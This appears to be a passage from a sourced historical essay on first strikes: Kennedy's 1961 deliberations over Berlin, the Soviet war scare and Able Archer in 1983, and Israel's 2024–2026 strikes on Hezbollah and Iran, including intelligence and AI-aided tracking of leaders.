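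Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had heard a similar warning in January. An *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian records a briefing at which Pentagon analysts told him that attacking Soviet forces could not reliably prevent unacceptable damage, even if the United States struck first. In September he advised Kennedy not to build forces for a "full first strike capability". He thought such a capability was almost certainly impossible to achieve, partly because the United States could not expect to destroy missile submarines at sea in a sudden attack. He also thought the Soviets would find such a force intolerable and might start an arms race. McNamara was planning for the years 1963 to 1967, so his advice doesn't prove that a strike would have failed in 1961, but the submarine problem already existed.

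Europe was even more exposed. An attack that destroyed every intercontinental missile would have left hundreds of medium-range launchers within range of America's allies. Kaysen's figures for the first wave look better than they should because they leave these launchers out.

Moral objections are harder to trace in the papers. After a briefing on nuclear war, probably the one in July, Kennedy said to his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race." Rusk wrote in his memoirs that he would never have helped to order a first strike, except possibly after a massive conventional attack on Western Europe. Both men were clearly appalled by nuclear war, but so was Kaysen, and it led him to design a first strike that would kill fewer people, which might have made a strike easier to order.

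Kennedy also had alternatives to a first strike. In *Report by Dean Acheson*, the former secretary of state urged him to decide early and in secret to accept nuclear war rather than give in to Khrushchev's demands. Kennedy preferred to negotiate. He exchanged private letters with Khrushchev, called up 150,000 reservists and strengthened his conventional forces. In July he had read a paper by Schelling that proposed using a few nuclear weapons to frighten the Soviets into bargaining, rather than to win. Paul Nitze, another adviser, opposed limited nuclear options for defending West Berlin, according to *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*.

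Of these reasons, the fear of missing a few weapons probably mattered most in the military case against a strike, since it applied even to the best version of the plan. But Kennedy did not have to decide whether the risk was worth taking as long as he could keep West Berlin without a war.

### Revealing the lead, and the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told a group of business leaders how large the American nuclear force was. He said that an enemy who provoked it would be committing "an act of self-destruction". He did not reveal how much the United States knew about Soviet missiles, but he made clear that Washington no longer believed the Kremlin's boasts. Burr writes that Kennedy approved the speech to impress on Khrushchev the importance of negotiating. The speech cannot have caused Khrushchev to drop his deadline, because he had done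 that four days earlier.

The advantage seemed fairly safe to reveal. Gilpatric could show that the United States knew the truth without showing how, and the Soviets could not build a large missile force in a few months. But although they were short of intercontinental missiles, they had hundreds of medium-range ones, which could reach much of the United States from Cuba. Khrushchev decided to send some there in the spring of 1962.

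*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* lists the myth of a Soviet lead, which better intelligence disproved in 1961 and 1962, among the factors that shaped the crisis. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that American superiority, together with the Jupiter missiles that the United States was placing in Europe, made Moscow suspect that Washington found a first strike attractive. He says the suspicion was right, because the Kennedy administration had "strongly considered" one during the Berlin crisis. That overstates what the documents show, which is closer to Burr's description that Kennedy and his aides briefly considered a limited strike in case the Berlin crisis turned violent. Soviet leaders could have feared an attack without knowing about Kaysen's paper, because the American force was large enough to alarm them.

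There are good reasons not to give the speech much of the blame. Soviet leaders already knew how few missiles they had, so Gilpatric told them only that the Americans knew it too. This made their bluff useless, but the weakness behind it would have worried them anyway. The Jupiters were a separate, older grievance. Senator Claiborne Pell had compared them to possible Soviet missiles in Cuba in a memo that reached Kennedy in May 1961, five months before the speech. Khrushchev also said he wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, a reasonable fear after the failed Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961.

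Gilpatric's speech may have made Khrushchev hurry, since he could no longer rely on boasts while he waited for his new missiles. It is much less likely that he would have kept missiles out of Cuba if Gilpatric had said nothing.

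## The Soviet Union in the early 1980s: a state that believed itself exposed

In the twenty years after the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union built the large missile force it had lacked in 1961. Yet in the early 1980s some of its leaders feared an American surprise attack so much that they made looking for signs of one their spies' top priority. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) describes how the Soviet build-up of the 1970s made Americans feel vulnerable too, and how the United States responded with its own. The American build-up alarmed Soviet leaders, as did what they had learned about how well the United States could find Soviet submarines.

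### What the United States could find

Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that Soviet missile submarines and mobile missiles were much easier to find than analysts had long assumed. Analysts had considered such weapons almost impossible to find, and believed that a country with enough of them had a secure second-strike force, meaning weapons it could expect to have left for retaliation after being attacked.

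The early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so those from the main bases had to sail into the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The US Navy listened for them with a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS. At a certain depth, changes in temperature and pressure keep bending sound back into the same layer of water, so the noise of a submarine can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. SOSUS gave only a rough position, but that was enough to send aircraft and quiet attack submarines to the area. An attack submarine could then follow a Soviet boat, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were trailing.

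In the 1970s the Soviet Navy responded with Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from close to home. The Deltas could stay in "bastions", home waters defended by the rest of the fleet and too shallow for sound to carry as far. In response, the Americans tried to detect the Deltas as they left port, towed long sonar arrays near the bastions, and reportedly tapped naval cables on the seabed, which revealed the timing of patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled knowing where individual Soviet submarines were. He felt sure that the navy could do "something quite serious" to the missile submarines at very short notice. This was never tested, but the Soviets had reason to believe it too, because of what they learned from their spy ring inside the US Navy.

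The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner, and most of it comes from after the worst of the scare. The Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, the SS-25, in 1985. That July a presidential directive ordered urgent work on ways to attack such weapons. According to an official history, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75% of them. Each launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, who probably talked by radio. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, so analysts also needed to read the messages and learn over time which sites the crews used. American missiles could then saturate the area with warheads. By 1988 a study had found that the Air Force could re-aim ten missiles in just under 12 minutes.

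Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admires the research but expects sceptics to object to how often it relies on phrases such as "likely" and "could have". Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time. Even if the United States had met its goal for destroying Soviet mobile missiles, a quarter to a half of them would have survived.

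### How exposed Soviet forces were

The fullest American account of the Soviet side is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House that drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. It describes a Soviet force of over 7,000 strategic weapons that was badly placed to survive a surprise attack. Only 15 to 18% of the missile submarines were normally at sea, and no long-range bombers stood ready for immediate take-off. The Soviets depended on missiles in silos, 95% of which could fire within minutes. If the United States attacked by surprise, the safest way to use them was to launch on warning, before the American warheads landed.

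That required enough warning, and a leader able to give the order. By 1983, new radars and satellites had increased the warning time for an attack by American land-based missiles from about 13 minutes to about 30. Late that year, however, the United States began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners thought these could hit Moscow in about 8 minutes. The missile's actual range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500. Probably no more than three men could authorise a nuclear launch, and in an emergency perhaps only the general secretary could. Three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985. Moscow therefore had reason to fear a decapitation strike, which is meant to kill a state's leaders or cut them off from their forces.

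The Board estimated that after a surprise attack the Soviets could have delivered only about 1,500 warheads, roughly a quarter of the 6,100 they needed to achieve their military aims. In 1961 Kaysen had thought that a few megatons on American cities might kill millions of people, so an American president would hardly have seen a strike that left the Soviets able to deliver 1,500 warheads as a success. The Soviet force could probably still have deterred a war, even though it was too exposed to fight the one its generals had planned.

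Soviet leaders were right that the United States wanted an advantage. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Washington used the arms-control talks of the 1980s and early 1990s to tip the nuclear balance in its favour. But a state can want superiority without planning to attack, and the Soviet warning system made it easy to confuse the two.

### Operation RYaN and the score

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American government was actively preparing for war and might strike first. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence both made warning of such an attack their main task. This effort was called RYaN, short for the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

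According to historian Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the signs Soviet intelligence planned to look for included full car parks at government offices, officials suddenly leaving dinners, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums moving their collections. In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its London station to report every two weeks, even if it had nothing new. Some officers there did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent what they could find. The reports added to Soviet leaders' worries, which led them to ask for more. The Board found that headquarters singled out a report on a local blood-donor campaign for praise, and that a junior officer had sent an urgent message after listening to a BBC report about cruise missiles.

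The KGB also had a computer model, which the Board says went into use in 1979. It held about 40,000 weighted pieces of data, reportedly on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it current, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The model set the total power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union relative to that.

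| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model had reached by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board's report also contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no sign that the model was connected to any war plan, or that the Politburo, the committee that ruled the country, had made plans based on it.

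The score depended on KGB analysts' belief that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. The model could not test that belief and measured only how close the United States was to such superiority. A fall in Soviet currency reserves could presumably bring the warning nearer even if the Americans had done nothing. The model thus treated a slow decline, the usual motive for preventive war, as a sign of imminent attack, so leaders who struck at a score of 39 would have called their attack preemption.

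Miles doubts that anyone would have acted on RYaN in 1983, because he thinks it was still a research project. A month before the Able Archer exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. The Warsaw Pact services did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986, and East Germany's spy chief considered it all a waste of time. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the Board's account of a working model that produced monthly reports for the Politburo. The two accounts may partly describe different things, with the Board's covering a running index of national power and Miles's covering an unfinished system for spotting preparations for an attack.

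### Able Archer, November 1983

Relations were already very bad in the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes. That year's exercise used new release procedures and moved NATO's forces, on paper, through every stage of alert. The Board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Soviet planners watched exercises especially closely because they assumed in their own war games that NATO would use one as cover for an attack.

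The Soviet response was unusual. According to the Board, air units stopped all flights from 4 to 10 November except for intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces went on 30-minute readiness around the clock, with priority targets assigned. The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. But American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation, and the alert was over by 11 November. Leonard Perroots, the senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, saw the alert and chose not to raise the alert level of American forces in response. The Board thought this decision was right, but that the officers in charge had acted on instinct because nobody had told them what the Soviets might be afraid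 of.

### Near miss or routine alert?

The story of a near miss began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled a telegram from Moscow, sent on 8 or 9 November, that reported an alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. The National Security Archive (2015), which obtained the Board's report after a 12-year fight, concluded that the war scare had been real. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (2015) presents the report as a damning verdict on American analysts' understanding of the Soviet Union.

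Those analysts had taken a much calmer view. A CIA paper of December 1983, also published by the National Security Archive, said that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a clash soon. A national intelligence estimate in May 1984 reached the same conclusion. The Board criticised that estimate as overconfident, but was fairly cautious in its own assessment of Able Archer. It had little doubt that the Soviets were worried and thought some units were preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike, but found the depth of the worry "difficult to gauge".

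Miles thinks there was no near miss. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence described Able Archer as an exercise, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear-release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. At its first two meetings after the exercise, the Politburo dealt mainly with domestic matters, whereas it had held an emergency session the day after the airliner was shot down. Miles dates the end of the alert to 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when a frightened Soviet command should have been most watchful. He also points to the night of 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once.

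Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. The Politburo's silence is hard to explain if its members had just feared for their lives. The calm reports from Prague and East Berlin are weaker evidence about Moscow, because the allies had agreed in 1981 that the Soviet Union could send their forces to war without consulting them. Soviet officers' later denials also call for some caution. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general, said in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, yet the Board cites a report that he had called it "imminent" in 1984. As for the evidence of a near miss, nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram in the open archives, and Miles notes that most accounts of a near miss depend on Gordievsky's memory of it.

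Some Soviet leaders had probably feared an American strike for several years, and local commanders probably took real precautions in November 1983. There is no good evidence that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering an attack. Although the Soviet Union felt exposed, its spies and listening posts helped it see that the NATO exercise that month was not a cover for an attack.

### Why fear did not lead to attack

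The Soviet Union met several of the conditions that are supposed to push an exposed state to strike first. Its submarines and bombers were vulnerable, its leaders expected only minutes of warning, and its doctrine favoured striking first if a NATO nuclear attack was imminent. It still did not attack, and the simplest explanation is that attacking would not have saved it. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, a 1968 Defence Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it launched first. In Ellsberg's terms, the critical risk was very high, meaning that Soviet leaders would have needed to be almost certain of an American attack before striking first made sense.

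Andropov may not have expected a sudden attack. In July 1981, two months after his warning to the KGB, he told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting. Miles found this in the East German files. Like Fearon's declining state, Andropov seems to have feared a bad peace more than an attack, but he did not conclude that he should fight first.

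Instead the Soviet Union spent heavily on protection. The Board lists many of the measures:

- Missile submarines on duty, which had needed up to four hours to launch before 1980, could do so within 20 minutes by the middle of the decade.
- In January 1983 the armed forces introduced a special alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress.
- Military procurement rose by 5 to 10% in 1983, apparently at the expense of civilian goods, and production of civilian aircraft fell by about 14%.
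- In 1984 the army stopped lending trucks and soldiers for the harvest.
- Planners expected 75% of the strategic force to be on highly survivable mobile launchers by the late 1990s, up from 25% in 1979.

Only some of these measures made war less likely. Mobile launchers made it safer for Soviet leaders to wait. Faster launch times also protected the weapons, but left less time to find out whether an alarm was false. The Board also noted that the Soviets had tried to hide many of their steps in November 1983, which was as consistent with planning a surprise attack as with fear of provoking one.

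### How much the score mattered

The Board said Soviet reliance on the computer model was probably a major factor in how leaders saw the danger of a surprise attack. It suspected that a numerical measure appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers. But it said it did not know how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

The timing suggests that the model's score contributed little to Soviet fear of an attack. If it had been the main source, the fear should have grown as the score fell. By 1984 the score was down to 45, only five points above the critical line, yet by the middle of that year KGB officers in London and Moscow sensed that headquarters was losing interest in RYaN. By early 1985 hardly anyone in the KGB took the threat seriously. The Board attributes the change mainly to events outside the model. The attack that Moscow had expected for more than two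 years had not come, and two of the men most suspicious of the United States were gone. Marshal Ogarkov had lost his post as chief of the General Staff, and Defence Minister Ustinov had died in December 1984.

The fear had many other sources. Soviet commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, new American missiles were arriving in Europe, and Andropov's advisers had told him that the country would keep falling behind. The score probably made the fear look scientific and gave officials who already held it something to cite. The demand for a report every two weeks may have done more harm, because it filled Moscow's files with alarming news that the officers who sent it did not believe.

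## Israel, Hezbollah and Iran, 2024–2026: striking before access is lost

Unlike Kennedy and the Soviet leaders of the early 1980s, Israel struck first, and did so three times in eighteen months. In September 2024 it blew up thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile launchers and generals. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a second war against Iran by killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel had spent years penetrating its enemies' communications before these attacks, and neither enemy had nearly as good intelligence on Israel. Neither had nuclear weapons, so Israel did not face the nuclear retaliation that Kennedy had to consider.

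### The pagers, September 2024

Hezbollah began firing rockets at Israel on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked from Gaza, and the two sides fought across the border for the next eleven months. Before the fighting began, Israel had already sold Hezbollah some of the equipment it would later blow up. The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* (2024) summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with two dozen officials. Since 2015, Hezbollah had bought about 15,000 walkie-talkies with explosives inside. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later set up shell companies in Budapest and Sofia to sell it rigged pagers, which began to arrive in the autumn of 2023. A year later, Hezbollah had about 5,000 of them in use.

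Israel expected Hezbollah fighters to carry pagers every day, even in peacetime, but to carry walkie-talkies reliably only in a large battle. Sources told The Jerusalem Post that the walkie-talkies might have killed as many as 15,000 fighters, but only if many conditions were met. Israel had therefore made pagers its first choice some years earlier. A former Israeli official told Axios that the pagers were meant to be the surprise opening blow of an all-out war (*Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation*, 2024).

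Israel could have started such a war in October 2023, when its generals and the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, recommended a major strike on Hezbollah, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu chose to concentrate on Gaza. The rigged devices were not yet fully in place then, but Israel still had not used them eleven months later.

The operation was at risk of discovery throughout. Earlier in 2024 an Israeli drone killed a Hezbollah technician who suspected that the walkie-talkies contained explosives. On 11 September Israel learned that some devices had gone to Iran for inspection. Five days later Netanyahu met his security chiefs to decide whether to "use it or lose it". Israel set off the pagers on the afternoon of 17 September and the walkie-talkies the next day. The Jerusalem Post puts the number of wounded at about 3,500, most of them Hezbollah members. According to early reports, the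 pagers killed at least nine people, including a child.

The Post's sources dispute that fear of exposure drove the decision. They say that Netanyahu had decided on a major strike by 12 September, days before any new danger to the operation, and that renewed worries brought the explosions forward by a week or two at most. But if Israel learned on 11 September that devices were in Iran, a decision on the 12th may have been a response to that news. Better evidence for the Post's view is that by August the head of the Mossad and the chiefs of military intelligence were urging a short campaign against Hezbollah's rockets, and Israel was moving forces north as the fighting in Gaza eased.

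Other evidence suggests that Israel acted in haste. Under the original plan, drones and missiles would have hit Hezbollah just as its communications failed. Instead, the heavy bombing that killed almost 500 people in one day came on 23 September, six days after the pagers exploded. RUSI's *Israel Gambles on All-Out Confrontation with Hezbollah* (2024), a commentary from a British defence think tank, calls the result "suboptimal" for Israel and argues that Netanyahu was reacting to events.

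Both accounts rest on unnamed officials, and each serves the interests of someone involved. Gallant phoned the American defence secretary only minutes before the explosions and refused to give details. The "use it or lose it" explanation that Israel later gave Washington was a good excuse for telling it so little. Netanyahu, who has taken credit for the operation, looks better if he chose the date himself. Most likely, the threat of exposure determined the date and brought a larger campaign forward by a week or two. Israel was already at war with Hezbollah and had other reasons to widen the fighting.

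Detonating the pagers also put Israel's other sabotage at risk, because Hezbollah then began looking for more tampered equipment. RUSI describes the detonation of the walkie-talkies as a second forced decision. Hezbollah's commanders could no longer trust their devices, so the leaders of its Radwan special forces met in person to plan a response. Israel killed their commander, Ibrahim Aqil, and more than a dozen of his subordinates at the meeting.

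Israel next targeted Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. It had been watching the group's leadership for two decades, partly through people it recruited to bug hideouts. According to The Times of Israel, Israel decided to strike Nasrallah after learning of a plan to move him to a bunker that would be harder to hit. This closely resembles the example of the missile sheds, except that the target was a person. Netanyahu approved the strike on 27 September, and Israel did not warn Washington, because it wanted to avoid American opposition. Nasrallah seems to have doubted that Israel would try to kill him, since he thought it did not want an all-out war. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire by the end of November.

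### June 2025: Iran's commanders and launchers

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, after American talks with Tehran that spring had failed to produce a nuclear agreement. It mainly wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, just as it had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting one. Years of spying had given Israel a way to do this while limiting Iran's ability to hit back.

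CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes how Israel smuggled attack drones into Iran and combined them with air strikes on mobile missile launchers and storage sites. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's pre-war force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in later waves.

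The loss of launchers cannot explain all of that fall. If 120, which is Israel's own figure, was a third of the launchers, about 240 were left, enough to fire far more than a few dozen missiles at a time. Israel had also bombed Iran's missile stores and killed some of the officers who would have organised the firing. Crews may have stayed under cover because Israeli aircraft were overhead, and Iran may have been saving missiles for a longer war.

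Scholars judging how well mobile missiles survive attack have relied heavily on the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. CSIS considers Israel's campaign a closer guide to an attack on nuclear forces, because Israel had prepared for years and had more at stake. But even by Israel's count, two-thirds of the launchers survived its campaign. Israel could accept that because the warheads were conventional, but a country attacking the nuclear forces of North Korea or China could not.

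Israel's knowledge of individual commanders was more precise. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, Israel redirected some missiles in flight as their targets moved. Amir Ali Hajizadeh commanded the aerospace force of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military organisation. Shortly before he died, he went from an office to a nearby apartment, and Israel adjusted the strike to follow him.

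Israel could also have tried to kill Khamenei. Before the war, officials raised the possibility of striking him and his closest advisers, but set it aside because Israel and the United States had agreed to prioritise the nuclear programme. President Donald Trump said during the war that the United States knew where Khamenei was hiding.

The war ended after 12 days. A preliminary American intelligence assessment, reported by RTÉ's *Iran-Israel war*, suggested that the American strikes had set the nuclear programme back by only a few months, though its analysts had limited confidence in it. Trump said the strikes had destroyed the programme. If the assessment was right, Israel and the United States would soon have the same reason to attack again.

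They would also be better informed because of the war. *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites a former American official who said the United States learned how Khamenei and the Guards moved and communicated under pressure during the 12 days of fighting. It later used this to predict his movements.

### What Israel could see in Tehran

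Many of the capabilities that Israel used to follow Iran's leaders came out of an exchange of cyberattacks that began around 2021. Unit 8200, the cyber and eavesdropping branch of Israeli military intelligence, disrupted Tehran's traffic, closed petrol stations and kept members of a pro-government militia from withdrawing cash. These disruptions hid a much broader effort in which the unit broke into phone networks, street cameras, payment systems and the internal security systems of government buildings. It also reached databases in which Iran's security forces listed where leaders would shelter in an emergency.

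Iran had made some of this easier by routing the country's internet traffic through central hubs so that it could cut off its citizens' access. Officials' messages passed through the same hubs, which Israel also penetrated. Meanwhile, the Mossad recruited informants inside the government.

The cameras were useful because leaders travel with people who are less careful than they are. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026) describes Israelis watching bodyguards and drivers arrive for work near Pasteur Street, where Khamenei had his compound. Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years before. According to The Daily Star's *How Khamenei was killed*, algorithms then built a file on each guard with his address, hours, route to work and the official he usually protected.

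Suppose three guards, each protecting a different general, park in the same street on a morning when two of them are normally off duty. An analyst watching one camera sees only a parked car, but software that holds files on all three guards can report a probable meeting.

Israeli officials say a new, classified AI platform searches all this material for clues to where leaders are and how they behave. They call it one of the most consequential advances in espionage of the past decade. They haven't explained how it works or how often it is right, and it is unclear whether the algorithms that compiled the guards' files are part of it. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli specialist on Iran who once served in Unit 8200, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI let Israel exploit data that was always available but nobody could process before.

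### The meeting on 28 February

For much of the year before Khamenei's death, Israeli intelligence tracked his meetings with his closest advisers, a circle known as the Group of Five. The group met almost every week, but not always in well-protected places. American and Israeli officers had included an attack on the group in the opening of their joint war plan.

On Monday 23 February Netanyahu phoned Trump to say that Khamenei and his advisers would be in one place in Tehran on Saturday, according to Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026). Trump asked the CIA to check. In his State of the Union address on Tuesday, he avoided dwelling on Iran so as not to frighten Khamenei into hiding. By Thursday the CIA had fully confirmed the meeting, and on Friday afternoon Trump gave the order to strike.

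The two governments had planned to attack at night and expected the leaders to meet in the evening. Landay, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Israel, US launched strikes as Iranian leader met with inner circle*, report that Israeli intelligence then detected a morning meeting, so the allies attacked earlier than planned. According to Axios, Netanyahu already knew on Monday that the meeting would be in the morning, but Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the change came at the last minute. Some officials credit the discovery to Israel and others to the CIA.

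Israeli jets took off at about 6 a.m. in Israel, and their missiles hit the compound just over two hours later, at about 9.40 a.m. in Tehran. Khamenei died in his residence, above ground and among members of his family. The missiles also killed other senior officials in a nearby building. The dead that day included the defence minister, the commander of the Guards and the head of the armed forces.

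### Whether intelligence chose the war or the hour

The intelligence clearly determined the hour of the attack, but its effect on the decision to fight is harder to judge because Israel and the United States had already considered several other dates.

Defence Minister Israel Katz said that in November 2025 Netanyahu set the goal of killing Khamenei and planned to do it in mid-2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026; see table).

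| Possible date | What leaders had in mind | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Israel could have struck Khamenei's circle but concentrated on nuclear sites | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Early January 2026 | Trump wanted to attack, and Netanyahu asked him to wait | Axios |
| About 21 February 2026 | Joint attack, postponed because of bad weather and other problems | Axios |
| Late March or early April 2026 | Joint attack, after time to build public support in America | Axios |
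| Mid-2026 | Israeli operation to kill Khamenei | Al-Monitor |

*The decisive conversation between Trump and Netanyahu before strike on Iran*, a Reuters investigation published by Ynet, reports that Trump had approved an operation against Iran in principle before deciding when or in what circumstances to attack. American ships and aircraft had been gathering for weeks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said afterwards that the operation had to happen anyway and that the rest was "a question of timing".

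Katz's explanation supports the same conclusion. He told Israeli intelligence officers that the attack had moved from mid-year to February mainly because of events inside Iran, Trump's position and the chance of a joint operation, according to The Defense Post's *Israel Initially Planned to Strike Iran in Mid-2026* (2026). He did not include access to Khamenei among the main reasons, even though the officers would probably have liked to hear that their work had decided the timing.

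Axios gives the intelligence a larger role, claiming that Netanyahu's call on 23 February set the war in motion. Its own reporting weakens this claim. The two governments had considered attacking around 21 February, so even before the call they had apparently stopped treating March as the earliest date. The call may still have ended their hesitation. Three people briefed on a later call between Netanyahu and Trump, less than 48 hours before the attack, told Reuters they thought the chance to kill Khamenei, which would soon pass, was a catalyst for Trump's final order.

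The decision to go to war did much to limit when Israel and the United States could catch Khamenei unprepared. If the advisers met almost every week, the attackers could otherwise have waited for the next meeting, as state A does in the worked example when it expects to find the missiles again soon. But once they meant to fight, they could expect to surprise him only at the very beginning, because any other opening would have given him time to go underground. An American official said they had to hit him first to keep the element of surprise. They then chose the morning of the attack to coincide with the meeting.

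Besides affecting the timing, the intelligence may have cut diplomacy short. On Thursday Trump's envoys called him from Geneva after hours of talks with Iranian officials. They said they would keep pushing for a deal if he wanted one, but that Iran would not accept terms that would satisfy him. Trump had to weigh another round of talks against a meeting two days away. Van Evera predicts this kind of haste, although Trump might have given up on the talks anyway.

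The intelligence may also have made the war look easier, since it let the attackers kill the enemy's leaders in the first minute. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* (2026) argues that the administration expected the killings to bring a quick victory, particularly after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January without losing anyone. Netanyahu told Trump that Iranians might rise up and overthrow their government. The CIA had warned that a hardliner would probably replace Khamenei, and American intelligence officials thought Israel's plans for toppling the regime were detached from reality. Trump acted on his spies' information about where Khamenei would be, but gave less weight to their views on what would happen after the killing.

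Trump later called the attack preemptive, saying he thought Iran was going to attack first. Israel had worried about an Iranian attack since January, when mass protests put Iran's government under pressure. The evidence from Tehran that Iran planned to attack is weak, since leaders about to start a war with Israel and the United States would be unlikely to gather above ground in their own headquarters. American intelligence agencies expected Iran to hit American bases, but in response to an Israeli attack. They also judged that Iran was unlikely to pose an immediate threat to the American mainland within a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

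The war's stated aims were mostly preventive: to destroy Iran's missiles and the factories that made them, to sink its navy and to stop it ever getting a nuclear weapon. Leaders also had other motives. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, suggested that one was revenge for an alleged Iranian plot to assassinate Trump. Saudi Arabia's crown prince had privately urged Trump to attack. The intelligence probably determined which morning the attack began and may have brought the war forward by some weeks, but there is little reason to think that Israel and the United States would have stayed at peace with Iran without it.

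### What AI contributed

According to published accounts, Israel tracked Nasrallah through recruited agents, bugs and years of surveillance. It did not need an AI platform to find and kill a hidden enemy leader. In Iran, too, the platform depended on material that spies and hackers had already collected.

Software probably helped to establish the routines of Khamenei's guards and advisers. But the most valuable information was that the leaders would meet on Saturday morning, and officials have not said whether it came from the platform, an intercepted message or an informant. They may have good reason to be vague, since praising software reveals less than hinting that someone close to Khamenei was talking. Fast analysis also mattered less in this strike than it might have, because the CIA took until Thursday to confirm what Netanyahu had told Trump on Monday.

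The attackers needed that notice because their jets were two hours away from Tehran. A camera that showed Khamenei crossing a courtyard would have been no use unless they also knew he would still be there two hours later. Israel also jammed mobile-phone antennas, according to Ynet's *'We knew Tehran like Jerusalem'*, presumably to stop warnings from getting through.

Once the attackers had crippled Iran's air defences, Israeli jets and drones could patrol over Iran constantly and fire soon after a sighting. Quick analysis is most useful in these conditions, as with the launcher that stops for only an hour. By the end of March the Israeli military counted more than 250 senior Iranian officials killed since the opening strike. Following so many people at once would be very hard without software, so the pace of the killing is better evidence for the platform's importance than Khamenei's death.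 But control of the air also raised the pace, and nobody outside the Israeli military can say how much each of the two contributed.

The Financial Times, as quoted in NDTV's *How Mossad Spies, Traffic Cameras Sealed Khamenei's Fate*, describes Israel's killing of a head of state as a political decision and not simply a technological achievement.

### Errors and Iranian countermeasures

Israel's knowledge had gaps. In early March it bombed a building in Qom where it said dozens of members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, were expected to gather. The members were unhurt because they had met online. An Israeli defence official later said the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill anyone, which is hard to reconcile with the original announcement. Iran's top intelligence officer escaped the first day's attacks. Khamenei's son Mojtaba was badly wounded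 that day but survived, partly because he had walked into a garden next to the residence.

In 2025 Iran restricted its security guards' use of mobile phones because it suspected that Israel was following leaders through them. Israeli officials say the restrictions set Israel back only for a time, since guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended. The restrictions also didn't stop street cameras from filming the guards as they arrived.

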